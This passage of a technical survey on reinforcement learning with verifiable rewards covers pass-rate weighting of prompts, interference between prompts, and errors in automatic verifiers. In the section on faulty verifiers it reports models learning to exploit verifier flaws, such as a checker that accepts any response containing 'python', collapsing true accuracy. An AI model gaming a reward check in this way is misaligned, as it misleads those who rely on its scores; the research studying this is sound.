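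This leaves fewer responses for the other prompts. With two responses, half of the groups at p = 0.5 have zero variance. Averaging over all responses would give a prompt with 64 responses 32 times the influence of one with 2, so SERA divides each response's advantage by its prompt's share of the budget. It can also skip prompts that are unlikely to produce a mixed group even with the maximum number of responses, which gives the hardest prompts no weight in that step. Like the first method from *Reinforce-Ada*, SERA takes its pass rates from earlier passes through the data.

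On ImageNet, where the exact gradient of ln p is available, SERA's updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 to that gradient (1 means the same direction). MaxRL's updates averaged 0.43 with the same number of guesses. The allocation used the true pass rates, so this is a best case. The next table gives results for SmolLM2-360M, trained on GSM8K and tested on a cleaned version of its test questions.

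| Method | Training responses, relative to MaxRL | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 6.8% | 84.4% |
| GRPO | 1 | 30.5% | 50.6% |
| PKPO, k = 16 | 1 | 19.9% | 90.2% |
| MaxRL | 1 | 32.6% | 72.2% |
| SERA | 1 | 33.0% | 77.3% |
| DARS-HW | 1.49 | 34.3% | 59.1% |

SERA scored five points higher than MaxRL at pass@256 with the same amount of sampling, and almost the same at pass@1. It reduced the drop in pass@256 caused by training, but the untrained model still scored seven points higher. DARS-HW, another method that gives hard prompts more responses, had the best pass@1 but used 50% more responses.

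The gains on larger models were similar. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SERA raised pass@512 over MaxRL by 7 points on BeyondAIME and by 6.7 points, or two of the 30 questions, on AIME 2025. On Qwen3-4B, it gained 8 points on BeyondAIME and tied on AIME 2025. That comparison used a MaxRL model that other researchers had trained and released, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

Researchers disagree about where extra responses do the most good. Chen and colleagues list rival methods that allocate them to the prompts with the largest expected learning gain, the largest expected reduction in variance or the best chance of a first success. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes nearly the opposite approach to SERA and gives fewer responses to prompts that repeatedly produce zero-variance groups.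 That saves compute on prompts the model can't learn yet, but with 16 responses, a prompt with a 0.01 chance of success per response usually looks the same as one the model can't solve.

### Updating on groups with no success

Heckel and colleagues instead train on failed groups. Their *asymmetric prompt weighting* keeps the usual form of the advantage, w(c/N)(r − c/N), but uses weights that rise steeply as the pass rate p = c/N falls. The simplest rule, Linear-R, uses w = 1/p. A wrong response then gets (1/p)(0 − p) = −1 at every nonzero pass rate, and the rule keeps this value when c is zero. Sqrt-R uses w = 1/(p√(1 − p)) and also gives −1 to each response in a failed group. Plateau-R has a constant effective gradient weight of one half below p = 0.5 and matches GRPO above it. It gives each response in a failed group −1/2.

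Linear-R uses MaxRL's formula but also applies it to groups with no correct response, which MaxRL skips. At p = 0.01 with 16 responses per group, these groups supply only 6% of the expected update but 28% of the noise, if scores have about the same length and are independent. This calculation favors skipping them.

When every response in a group is wrong, the update carries little information about which answer is correct. It moves the model away from the answers it tried and towards others that it already gave high probability. Suppose the model has one adjustable parameter per answer, and gives three wrong answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.09 and the correct answer 0.01. If every response in the group is the first wrong answer, the update lowers that answer's parameter by 0.4 and raises the others by 0.3, 0.09 and 0.01. The parameter for the second wrong answer therefore rises 30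 times as much as the one for the correct answer.

Most of the update cancels when averaged over many failed groups, leaving ∇p/(1 − p), a small push towards the correct answer. This push arises because the failures never include the correct answer. If the model has no chance of producing one (p = 0), the push is also zero and the update is pure noise.

Yet training on failed groups helped on the arithmetic puzzles, where the model started at a pass rate of about 0.025. When Heckel and colleagues left these groups out for Plateau-R, training became less stable and ended at a lower pass rate. A smaller learning rate fixed the instability, but the final pass rate was still lower. Failed groups may help by moving the model away from repeated mistakes and so keeping its responses more varied, though Heckel and colleagues didn't test this explanation. The average update for a single prompt wouldn't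 show such an effect.

The paper better supports its explanation of why the weighting itself helps most in training from scratch. On the puzzles, the rules performed alike for the first 150 to 200 steps. At step 220 many prompts still had low pass rates, and only the asymmetric rules kept improving on them. On MATH, where the model started at 0.38, almost no prompts had low but nonzero pass rates by step 90, so extra weight on such prompts had little effect. The rules also reached similar final performance on another set of mathematics problems, with a model that had already been trained on a stronger model's reasoning.

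Their theory supports the same conclusion. In their idealized model, p rises at a rate proportional to w(p) p(1 − p). They look for the weight that reaches a target pass rate soonest, with the total weight between the starting rate and the target held fixed, since otherwise a larger weight would always be faster. GRPO's large-group weight takes the fewest updates. If each update takes 1/p responses, because the trainer has to wait for a success, Sqrt-R takes the fewest responses. To raise p from 0.03 to 1, Sqrt-R needs 25% fewer responses than GRPO. To raise it from 0.1 to 1, GRPO needs 10% fewer updates than Sqrt-R. The model covers one prompt and infinitely large groups, which never fail completely, so it supports the extra weight on hard prompts but not the updates on failed groups.

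Those updates can also dominate the gradient at the very start of training, as they did when Heckel and colleagues trained a Llama model on GSM8K from a pass rate of 1.3%. At that rate, at least 80% of groups of 16 would have had no success. The researchers switched off the updates on these groups for the first 50 or 100 steps, depending on the batch size, and Plateau-R then finished slightly ahead of GRPO. Chen and colleagues describe a method called POLARIS that instead adds a stored success from earlier in training to a failed group. The stored success shows the model a correct answer, but an older version of the model generated it, so the update is no longer on-policy.

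## When extra weight on hard prompts does harm

On any single prompt, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 multiplied by k(1 − p)^(k−1), where p is the model's pass@1 on that prompt. This factor is never negative, so a small step that raises one can't lower the other. Yet training for pass@k can leave a model with a lower average pass@1 across prompts than it started with. The tiny weight that pass@k gives to easy prompts explains why pass@1 on them stops improving, but not why it falls.

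Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, attribute the harm to the parameters that prompts share. An update that improves performance on a hard prompt can reduce it on an easy one, and a large weight on the hard prompt increases the damage.

### How prompts interfere

A small step of size η along ∇p(x), the gradient of the pass rate on prompt x, changes the pass rate on another prompt x′ by about η ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′). Learning to solve x therefore helps with x′ if the dot product is positive and hurts if it is negative, in which case the two prompts *interfere negatively*.

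Write g for the average of ∇p over all prompts, which is the direction that raises the average pass rate fastest. The *agreement* of a prompt is a(x) = ∇p(x) · g. Improving a prompt with negative agreement lowers the average pass rate. Now give each prompt a weight w, so that the update is the average of w ∇p. Its effect on the average pass rate is proportional to its dot product with g, which is

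**average of w·a = (average of w) × |g|² + cov(w, a).**

The first term is never negative. The second term is the covariance between weight and agreement, which is negative when the prompts with the largest weights tend to have the lowest agreement. If a negative covariance is larger in magnitude than the first term, the update lowers average pass@1. Barakat and colleagues derive this for pass@k, but the proof works for any pass-rate weight. With equal weights the covariance is zero, so a small enough step never lowers the average.

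The paper's smallest example has two prompts with nearly the same features but opposite answers. The easy prompt has the features (1, −0.1) and the hard one (1, 0.1). The model has one parameter per feature and starts out strongly biased towards the easy prompt's answer, so its pass rates are 0.86 on the easy prompt and 0.10 on the hard one. The two gradients point in almost exactly opposite directions, with (−0.122, 0.012) for the easy prompt and (0.090, 0.009) for the hard one. Their average g is (−0.016, 0.011). The easy prompt's agreement with g is 0.00207, and the hard prompt's is −0.00134.

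Pass@10 gives the hard prompt a weight of 3.88 and the easy one a weight of almost zero. The average of w·a is therefore ½ × 3.88 × (−0.00134) = −0.0026, the sum of a first term of +0.0007 and a covariance of −0.0033. After one step of size 5, average pass@10 rises from 0.83 to 0.95 and average pass@1 falls from 0.48 to 0.46.

The same agreements imply that any rule that gives the hard prompt more than about 1.5 times the weight of the easy one lowers average pass@1 here. In the table, a cosine of 1 means the update points along g, and a negative cosine means average pass@1 falls.

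| Objective | Hard prompt's weight relative to the easy one's | Cosine with g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average pass rate (RLOO) | 1 | 1 |
| Arcsine (GRPO, large groups) | 1.2 | 0.94 |
| 2√p | 2.9 | −0.66 |
| pass@2 | 6.3 | −0.74 |
| ln p | 8.6 | −0.75 |
| pass@10 | about 17 million | −0.77 |

Other objectives share this problem with pass@k. The log of the pass rate does nearly as badly, and even the gradient of 2√p, which favors hard prompts only mildly, points in the wrong direction. GRPO avoids the problem because it also gives extra weight to the easy prompt.

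This example describes one small step from one particular model. The second feature separates the two prompts, so with enough training the model could learn to solve both. Barakat and colleagues accept that pass@1 may recover later in a run. The example also assumes the hard prompt is the one with negative agreement. If no prompt has negative agreement, no weighting can lower the average in a small step.

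### Measuring interference in language models

Barakat and colleagues looked for this pattern in two real models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 32 responses to each of 2,000 MATH problems, computed gradients for just the last hidden layer, and kept only the problems that the model almost always or almost never solved.

| Model | Hard prompts kept | Easy prompts kept | Average agreement, equal weights | Average agreement, pass@k weights |
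| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion | 86 (below 0.10) | 464 (above 0.85) | +0.0028 | −0.0011 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 29 (below 0.05) | 627 (above 0.85) | +0.030 | −0.274 |

Agreement was mostly negative on the hard prompts and positive on the easy ones. On the Llama model, the sign flipped for every combination of cut-offs tested.

The filter makes a conflict much easier to find because it removes the prompts of medium difficulty, which might have agreed with both groups. The weights are also extreme. The reported values of roughly 12, 4 and 1 match pass@32 for prompts with one, two and three correct responses out of 32, while the easy prompts had weights near 10⁻²⁸. Training on this set with these weights is practically the same as training on the hard prompts alone, with at most three correct responses to estimate each gradient. I would not attribute the negative cluster to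 noise, because independent noise would scatter the agreements around zero instead of pushing them below it. The size of the cluster is uncertain, however.

 The authors themselves call these experiments stress tests.

They also measured interference between pairs of programming prompts. On HumanEval, 5.6% of pairs interfered negatively for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. Among 60 MBPP prompts, 23.3% of pairs did for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this must be sampling error, because the HumanEval pair with the strongest measured interference consists of two prompts that the model solved every time, and a pass rate that close to 1 has a gradient close to zero.

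The better evidence comes from a training run without the filter. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on 2,000 MATH problems, updating only a small set of added parameters, and repeated the run with five seeds. They tested each checkpoint on all 500 MATH-500 problems, with 32 responses per problem, and measured the angle between the two gradients on the same problems.

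| Training step | pass@1 | pass@8 | Cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | +0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@1 fell by 2.4 points and pass@8 rose by 1.7, each with a margin of about half a point. Walder and Karkhanis found that larger models lost less pass@1 for each point of pass@k gained, but they measured both changes against ordinary training instead of the starting model. The gradients were almost perpendicular at the start and began to conflict during training, so a check before training would have missed the problem. The experiment covers only one small model and one value of k. It also has no matching run trained for pass@1, so it can't show how much of the decline comes from the weighting.

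Training only on hard problems is the extreme case of giving them extra weight, and it can do the same kind of damage. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) pre-trained an image classifier on handwritten digits, some much rarer than others, and then trained it further with GRPO. Training on mostly rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later declined as the model forgot the common ones. Training on mostly common digits also lowered pass@k. The researchers report a similar trade-off in language models. Training on hard problems added the most to the range of problems a model could solve, but prolonged training on them made it forget how to solve easy ones.

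### Does every gain in pass@1 have a price?

Interference can also work in the other direction, with easy prompts improving at the expense of hard ones. In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, every gain in average pass@1 lowers the pass rate of some prompt.

The theorems describe a model with a fixed set of solution strategies, each of which solves a given prompt with a fixed probability. The model picks a strategy at random, using the same selection probabilities for every prompt, and training changes only those selection probabilities.

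The first theorem assumes *exclusive specialization*, meaning that for each strategy there are some prompts that only it can solve. The strategies' shares add up to 1, so raising one strategy's share lowers another's, and the model does worse on the prompts that only the other strategy can solve. The theorem also holds under a weaker assumption, in which the other strategies have a small chance of solving those prompts.

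Even when each strategy is the best on some prompt, shifting share between strategies can raise average pass@1 without lowering any prompt's pass rate. In Liu's example, two specialists each solve their own prompt every time and the other's 90% of the time. A third strategy solves both prompts 96% of the time and is the best on a third prompt. Shifting share from the specialists to this generalist, in the right proportions, has this effect.

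The second theorem also assumes that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest prompt. Training on the average pass rate makes the model use all of these strategies less often, so its pass rate on that prompt falls, and the starting model must overtake the trained one in pass@k at some large k. Without this assumption, the pass rate on some prompt still falls, but the starting model need not overtake the trained one. A third result shows that under exclusive specialization, pass@1 cannot improve if training may not lower the pass rate on any prompt.

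The earlier example in which 60% of prompts need one method and 40% need another fits these assumptions exactly. Suppose the model starts by using the first method 90% of the time:

| Shares of the two methods | Average pass@1 | Average pass@8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start: 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Best for the average pass rate: 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Best for the average of ln p: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.99 |

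Here the log objective buys a large gain in pass@8 with a loss in pass@1, and plain pass-rate training does the reverse.

MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's pass@1 and usually improved pass@k over the starting model. The theorems compare a trained model with its own starting point, so beating GRPO on both measures doesn't contradict them, but beating the starting model at every k would if both assumptions held. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) says maximum-likelihood training improves pass@N for all N. That claim is too strong, because MaxRL raised pass@1 but lowered pass@256 in *SERA*'s GSM8K experiment.

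Where MaxRL did improve both, the most likely explanation is that the assumptions didn't hold. Starting models put substantial probability on responses that solve nothing, such as answers in the wrong format, and moving probability away from those responses doesn't lower the success rate on any prompt. The large gain that *Is it RL or Data?* reports from rewarding only correct formatting is consistent with this. Liu's model also leaves out that a real model reads the prompt before it picks a method, can learn to pick better, and can become more reliable at a method through training. The theorems probably describe late training better than early training, because by then these gains have run out.

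Liu trained no models but checked the predictions against published results for Qwen2.5-7B. On the Omni-MATH benchmark, the GRPO-trained model led its starting model by 14.9 points at k = 1 and by 3.0 at k = 64, but trailed it by 0.8 at k = 256. On MATH-500, it stayed ahead at every k up to 256. Both patterns fit the theory, which can't predict where the two models' curves cross unless the strategies are known.

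### Can the model learn from its rare successes?

Extra weight on hard prompts is wasted if the model can't learn from the few correct responses it finds. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* identified prompts that the model seemed unable to learn from in this way. Their gradients were less similar to one another than those of easy prompts, which suggested that the model couldn't learn from these prompts because it lacked a useful common representation of them.

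Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B five times with GRPO on 1,023 MATH problems. The average reward on the supposedly unlearnable prompts did rise, by 0.04 per 100 steps, compared with 0.11 for prompts classed as learnable and 0.38 for easy ones.

Much of the difference in gradient similarity came from the number of correct responses behind each estimate. The unlearnable prompts had a median of 8 correct responses out of 200, and the easy prompts had 65. Averaging fewer responses leaves more noise in the gradient, which makes two gradients look less alike. If the noise in a single response's gradient has a squared length ν times that of the true gradient, averaging m responses shrinks the expected similarity by a factor of roughly 1/(1 + ν/m). With ν = 20, that factor is 0.29 for m = 8 and 0.76 for m = 65, so the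 easy prompts' gradients would look 2.7 times as similar even if the true gradients were equally alike.

Chakma and colleagues found that, before any correction, the gradients of easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of the unlearnable prompts. Using 11 correct responses for every prompt reduced the ratio to 1.5, so some real difference seems to remain. But only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had that many correct responses, and these were presumably the easier ones, so the corrected ratio may not hold for the rest.

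Hard prompts also contribute to fewer updates, because more of their groups are all wrong. The unlearnable prompts contributed to 2.1 updates per run on average, the learnable ones to 3.1 and the easy ones to 5.3. Extra weight or extra sampling could make up for this. But 22% of the unlearnable prompts contributed at least as often as the average learnable prompt and still improved slowly, so something other than infrequent updates is slowing their improvement. Chakma and colleagues suggest that the model may learn little from the accepted responses, for example because the reasoning is poor, but they couldn't check because they hadn't stored the responses.

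The classification of prompts as hard is unreliable. When difficulty was measured twice with the same model and a cut-off of 0.1, the predicted overlap between the two sets of hard prompts (those in both sets as a share of those in either) was 63% with 8 responses per prompt and 73% with 16. An overlap of 90% would take about 242 responses per prompt. Of 218 prompts excluded because they had earned no reward in training, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 later attempts.

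Noise in the estimated pass rate is a bigger problem for a filter that discards prompts permanently than for a rule that reweights them at every step. In a group of 16 samples, a prompt with p = 0.1 yields one success about a third of the time, for a MaxRL factor N/c of 16, and three or more successes about a fifth of the time, for a factor of at most 5.3. Under reweighting, these errors average out over many visits to the prompt, and the exact weight for small groups already accounts for them. Even for filters, the damage may be limited. Chakma and colleagues compared two filters that removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal, and the resulting models differed by less than one point, although the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size.

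### When the verifier is wrong

Training on accepted responses that are wrong is worse than not training on them at all. As *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) sets out formally, the p in every weight is an acceptance rate, so a wrong response counts as a success if the verifier accepts it.

Suppose the model never solves a certain prompt, but 1% of its responses contain a mistake that the verifier misses. Then p = 0.01, and following ∇p makes that mistake more likely. The update is ∇p under RLOO and ∇p/p under the log objective, which is 100 times as large. The multiplier is smaller for MaxRL when it samples few responses per prompt. With 16 responses, its update is 14 times as large as RLOO's.

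False successes are also most common, as a share of all successes, on the prompts that get the most weight. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the formula. If the true pass rate is α and the verifier accepts a fraction ε of wrong responses, the share of accepted responses that are wrong is (1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε). For ε = 0.01:

| True pass rate | Acceptance rate | Share of accepted responses that are wrong | Weight under ln p |
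| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.010 | 100% | 100 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 50% | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.109 | 8.3% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 | 1.0% | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.901 | 0.1% | 1.1 |

Suppose a trainer reinforces the accepted responses to these five prompts without a baseline. Wrong responses receive 2% of the total reinforcement with equal weights and 32% with 1/p weights.

How much harm this does depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, distinguish random errors, which are equally likely on any wrong response, from systematic ones, which depend on something in the response. With random errors, the acceptance rate is ρ⁺ + Jα, where α is the true pass rate, ρ⁺ is the false-positive rate, ρ⁻ is the false-negative rate and J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. Its gradient is therefore J times the gradient of α. On a prompt that the model never solves, this gradient is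 zero, so a weight of 100 multiplies noise but doesn't push the model towards any particular mistake.

Random false positives even reduce the extra weight that the log objective puts on hard prompts. Maximizing ln(ρ⁺ + Jα) is the same as maximizing ln(α + ρ⁺/J), which has the form of SoftmaxGRPO's objective. With a false-positive rate of ρ⁺ = 10% and no false negatives, a prompt with a true pass rate of α = 0.01 gets a weight of about 8 instead of 100.

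The hundredfold figure applies in full to systematic errors. With a wrong answer key, for example, the verifier rejects the right answer and accepts one specific mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite wrong reference solutions for 11% of HumanEval's problems and annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query tasks. A prompt with a wrong key looks very hard, so it gets a large weight as long as the model occasionally makes the matching mistake.

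Rule-based mathematics checkers have the opposite weakness. They rarely accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of notation. These rejections also make prompts look harder than they are, so the extra weight goes toward teaching the model the notation that the checker accepts.

### What experiments with faulty verifiers have tested

Gupta and Joshi review 58 studies of verifier errors and describe none that compares pass-rate weights under a faulty verifier. The hundredfold figure is therefore a derivation, and nobody seems to have measured how much damage the extra weight does in training. Existing experiments do show which verifier errors would be worth worrying about.

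Random errors mostly slow learning. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a Qwen model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that training improves the model as long as J is positive, and that false positives often do more damage than false negatives at the same J.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. When researchers made a verifier accept any response containing the word "python", true pass@1 ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a clean verifier. In these experiments, the damage grew with the product of how often the starting model produced the trigger and how much the trigger raised the reward. Extra weight on hard prompts would presumably act as a third factor, and might let the model exploit a trigger that is too rare to matter under equal weights.

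Leaky tests don't always cause this harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) audited 2,821 rewarded programs that a stricter set of tests had rejected, and found that 48% were actually wrong. Most of the others had been rejected because of faults in the stricter tests or in how they were run. Training on the leaky tests inflated the reward, but accuracy on held-out problems did not change and false positives did not increase.

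Two further papers leave the matter far from settled. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached a peak score of 0.704 on programming problems with one model as the verifier and 0.871 with another, but each score comes from a single run, so it is unclear how much false positives contributed. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) corrects the update for known error rates, but it estimates one pair of rates for the whole dataset and leaves rates that vary with difficulty to future work. A rule that weights hard prompts heavily would need accurate error rates for those prompts.

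### Mistakes that many prompts share

Interference can contain a verifier's errors or spread them. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this by training a transformer of about 100,000 parameters on single-digit multiplication. The task had 64 prompts and 100 possible answers, few enough to compute every probability exactly. For each prompt, the verifier accepted the right answer and exactly one wrong answer. The researchers varied how many prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer.

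Before training, 13% of accepted responses were wrong. Training with GRPO in groups of eight lowered this figure by about 10 percentage points when each prompt had its own wrong answer, but raised it by 66 points when all the prompts had the same wrong answer. This difference disappeared when the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model.

This happens because all prompts update the same parameters. Training on a prompt whose verifier accepts the wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all prompts, and training on one whose verifier rejects it makes it less likely. If the prompts' gradients align and the model gives the wrong answer with probability h on each prompt, an accepting prompt pushes that probability up in proportion to h(1 − p), and a rejecting prompt pushes it down in proportion to hp.

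Li and colleagues didn't vary the pass-rate weight, but its effect can be calculated from their formula, where w(p) multiplies both pushes. With equal weights, two rejecting prompts with p = 0.5 are enough to cancel an accepting prompt with p = 0.01. It takes 99 with 1/p weights, and about 14 with MaxRL in groups of 16. Giving hard prompts more weight therefore weakens the protection that the other prompts provide.

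Repairing the verifier helps most where it accepts mistakes that the model makes on many prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. Removing a wrong answer shared by all prompts left the model 8 points more accurate than removing wrong answers scattered across prompts, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. The verifier's reward was at least 0.97 in every case, so it did not reflect the difference.

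## How to compare objectives and choose one

Papers that introduce an update rule usually report that it beats GRPO. It is often hard to tell why, because a new rule tends to change several things at once: how much each prompt counts, the size of the updates, and the balance between moving the model towards correct responses and moving it away from wrong ones.

Decugis and colleagues set out to separate these effects. They write the expected update for a prompt as a(p) S₁ − b(p) S₀, where S₁ and S₀ are again the mean scores of correct and wrong responses. Two rules can then differ in three ways:

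- **Difficulty**: the pass rates at which a(p) and b(p) are large.
- **Sign**: whether a(p) and b(p) are equal.
- **Scale**: how large both are overall.

One version of pass@8 training rewards a response only when it is the sole success in a set of eight. Compared with RLOO, it moves weight to hard prompts, ignores wrong responses and shrinks the average update. In the 7-billion-parameter experiments of Decugis and colleagues, its gradient was 4% as large as the baseline's, while MaxRL's was 2.8 times as large. Giving every rule the same step size required learning rates that differed by a factor of 75. Decugis and colleagues made this correction when they compared how quickly responses lost variety, but they describe their benchmark comparisons as changing only the advantages, so differences in scale may remain there.

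### Emphasis on hard prompts at two model sizes

Decugis and colleagues multiply the usual advantage, r − p, by (1 − p)^(α−1) to change only how prompts are weighted by difficulty. The weight is w(p) = (1 − p)^(α−1), which equals the pass@α weight up to a constant when α is a whole number. With α = 1, the rule maximizes the average pass rate. They call this baseline GRPO, although it omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

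A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter code model were trained on 25,000 competitive programming problems. The table gives results on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, though the training problems did not cover mathematics.

| Rule | w(p) | 7B code, pass@1 | 7B code, pass@100 | 32B code, pass@1 | 32B code, pass@100 | 32B AIME, pass@1 |
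| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 1 | 1 | 37.4% | 62.5% | 62.0% | 83.7% | 46.1% |
| α = 2 | 1 − p | 40.3% | 66.0% | 61.2% | 82.9% | 27.4% |
| Asymmetric power | p² + (1 − p)² | 40.0% | 64.9% | 62.8% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| FADE | changes during training | 40.7% | 68.2% | 63.1% | 85.3% | 52.7% |

Giving hard prompts extra weight improved the small model's results on both programming measures. It made little difference to the large model's programming results and cut its AIME score by almost 19 points. Decugis and colleagues suggest that small models have more to learn from hard problems.

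The researchers' explanation is a tradeoff between information and noise. Measured pass rates near 0 or 1 give noisy gradients, so if the model learned equally from every prompt, prompts with pass rates near 0.5 should get the largest effective gradient weight. Harder prompts should get more weight only if the model learns more from them. For example, when the average pass rate is 0.5, α = 3 is justified only if prompts at 0.25 carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as prompts at 0.5. The researchers inferred this signal from which rule performed best and did not measure it.

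The two sets of runs differ in more than model size. The small model started with an average pass rate of about 0.3, while the large one started at about 0.5 on a dataset from which the researchers had removed easy problems. The models also had different training histories. The published error margins come from resampling responses, so they don't include variation between training runs.

The "asymmetric power" rule gives a correct response an advantage of (1 − p)² and a wrong one −p². The gap between the two is p² + (1 − p)², which is 1 when p is 0 or 1 and falls to one half when p is one half. The rule therefore treats hard and easy prompts alike, although its name suggests a focus on hard ones. It did best on AIME with the large model, so the damage from α = 2 may have come from neglecting easy prompts, but this is a guess based on one run of each rule.

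### Does the balance of signs matter?

Decugis and colleagues also test rewarding correct responses and punishing wrong ones by different amounts. Their asymmetric GRPO leaves the advantage of a correct response at 1 − p and changes that of a wrong one to −p/δ. They report that punishing failures more, by setting δ below 1, keeps responses varied and speeds up early learning, but that the gains later fade. They also found that favoring successes makes responses less varied.

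However, changing δ also changes the weight on each prompt:

w(p) = (1 − p) + p/δ.

Halving δ from 1 to 0.5 changes each prompt's weight from a constant 1 to 1 + p, so the objective becomes p + p²/2. A nearly solved prompt then counts about twice as much as a nearly hopeless one. An experiment meant to vary only the sign therefore also shifts emphasis towards easy prompts.

When training is on-policy, the sign of the advantage has no separate effect on the expected update. The balanced rule with advantages (1 + p)(r − p) gives a correct response 1 − p² and a wrong one −p − p². Both are higher than the asymmetric advantages by p(1 − p). Like a baseline, this constant doesn't change the expected update, so the two rules differ only in noise.

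This conflicts with Decugis and colleagues' theory. Their formula for the change in entropy, a measure of how varied the responses are, contains a "drift" term equal to (a(p) − b(p)) times the current entropy. Adding a constant to every advantage changes this term but not the expected update, so it can't change entropy in a small step. The mistake comes from replacing a product of two gradients with the average of advantage times log-probability. The covariance of advantage and log-probability would be correct, and it leaves no drift term. The printed formula also implies that entropy rises when a(p) exceeds b(p), whereas the accompanying text describes it as collapsing faster.

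The sign could still matter in their runs because they were not strictly on-policy. Some machines generated responses while others updated the model, and the updates used clipping. The scores of slightly old responses need not average to zero under the current model, so a negative constant pushes the model away from its recent responses, which might well keep its output varied.

At 7 billion parameters, asymmetric rules, which punished failures more, put up to 90% of the weight change into the output layer, compared with less than 10% for balanced rules. Most of that change lay along a single direction, which lowered the probability of text unrelated to code, such as words in Chinese or Russian. Repeatedly resetting the last four layers towards their starting values removed most of the asymmetric rule's gains but improved the balanced rule's results. At 32 billion parameters, the output layer's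 share was about 4% for an asymmetric rule and 0.7% for the balanced one. Running the balanced rule (1 + p)(r − p) as well would show how much of these differences comes from the emphasis on easy prompts.

### FADE: changing the emphasis during training

FADE, short for Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy, adjusts α and δ as training proceeds. It sets

α = 3(1 − p̄)/(2p̄), limited to between 1 and 3,

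where p̄ is the recent average pass rate. So α stays at 3 until the average reaches one third, then falls to 1 by the time it reaches 0.6. The second setting, δ, stays at 1 while entropy is above a target, for which half the starting value worked best. Below the target, δ falls with entropy, to no less than 0.3. The pass-rate weight is

w(p) = (1 − p)^(α−1) [(1 − p) + p/δ].

At the start of training, FADE's expected update uses the pass@3 weight, which favors hard prompts. Late in training, with α = 1 and δ = 0.5, the weight is 1 + p, which mildly favors easy ones.

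FADE's clearest gain is in speed. On an older version of LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 56.1% after 30,000 steps with FADE, compared with 56.3% after 50,000 steps with α fixed at 2. On the newer version, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the baseline by 1.1 points at pass@1, which is within the error margins. FADE also recovered the AIME accuracy that α = 2 had lost, but the asymmetric power rule scored higher.

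In the small model, adapting only α made entropy collapse, and adapting only δ lowered pass@100, compared with adapting both. A fixed schedule fitted to the values from a successful run also gave less varied answers, so having the settings respond to the model seems to matter. The published pseudocode is worth checking before reproducing FADE. Its running averages give the newest batch 98% of the weight, so they barely smooth anything, and it appears to subtract one mean for the whole batch, although the stated weights require a mean for each prompt.

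### Comparing rules at equal update length

Zheng treats the choice of objective as a choice of one number, γ, in the family w(p) = p^(−γ). Setting γ = 0 gives the average pass rate and γ = 1 gives its logarithm. Values above 1 favor hard prompts even more than the logarithm does. With N responses per prompt, the weight is the first N terms of a series:

w(p) = 1 + γ(1 − p) + γ(γ + 1)/2 · (1 − p)² + …

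At γ = 1 this is MaxRL's series. As with other rules for finite groups, a suitable coefficient for each number of correct responses makes the estimate exact on average. The update is the mean score of the correct responses times a multiplier that depends on c, the number correct. For groups of 16, Zheng's formula gives these values:

| γ | Large-group objective | Weight as p approaches 0 | Multiplier, 1 correct | Multiplier, 8 correct |
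| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | p | 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2√p | 4.5 | 0.28 | 0.71 |
| 1 | ln p | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −2/√p | 49 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 2 | −1/p | 136 | 8.5 | 1.9 |

A lone success moves the model less than a group with many successes does when γ < 1, and more when γ > 1.

The noise in one prompt's update has two parts. If m is the multiplier (zero when every response fails) and V is the variance of a single correct response's score, the total is

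Var(m) |S₁|² + E[m²/c] V.

The first part of the variance comes from chance variation in the number of successes, and the second from differences among the successful responses. Both grow with the square of the multiplier. At γ = 2, a lone success contributes 8.5 times as much to the signal as at γ = 1, but 72 times as much variance to the second part. A few lucky responses can therefore outweigh the rest of a batch.

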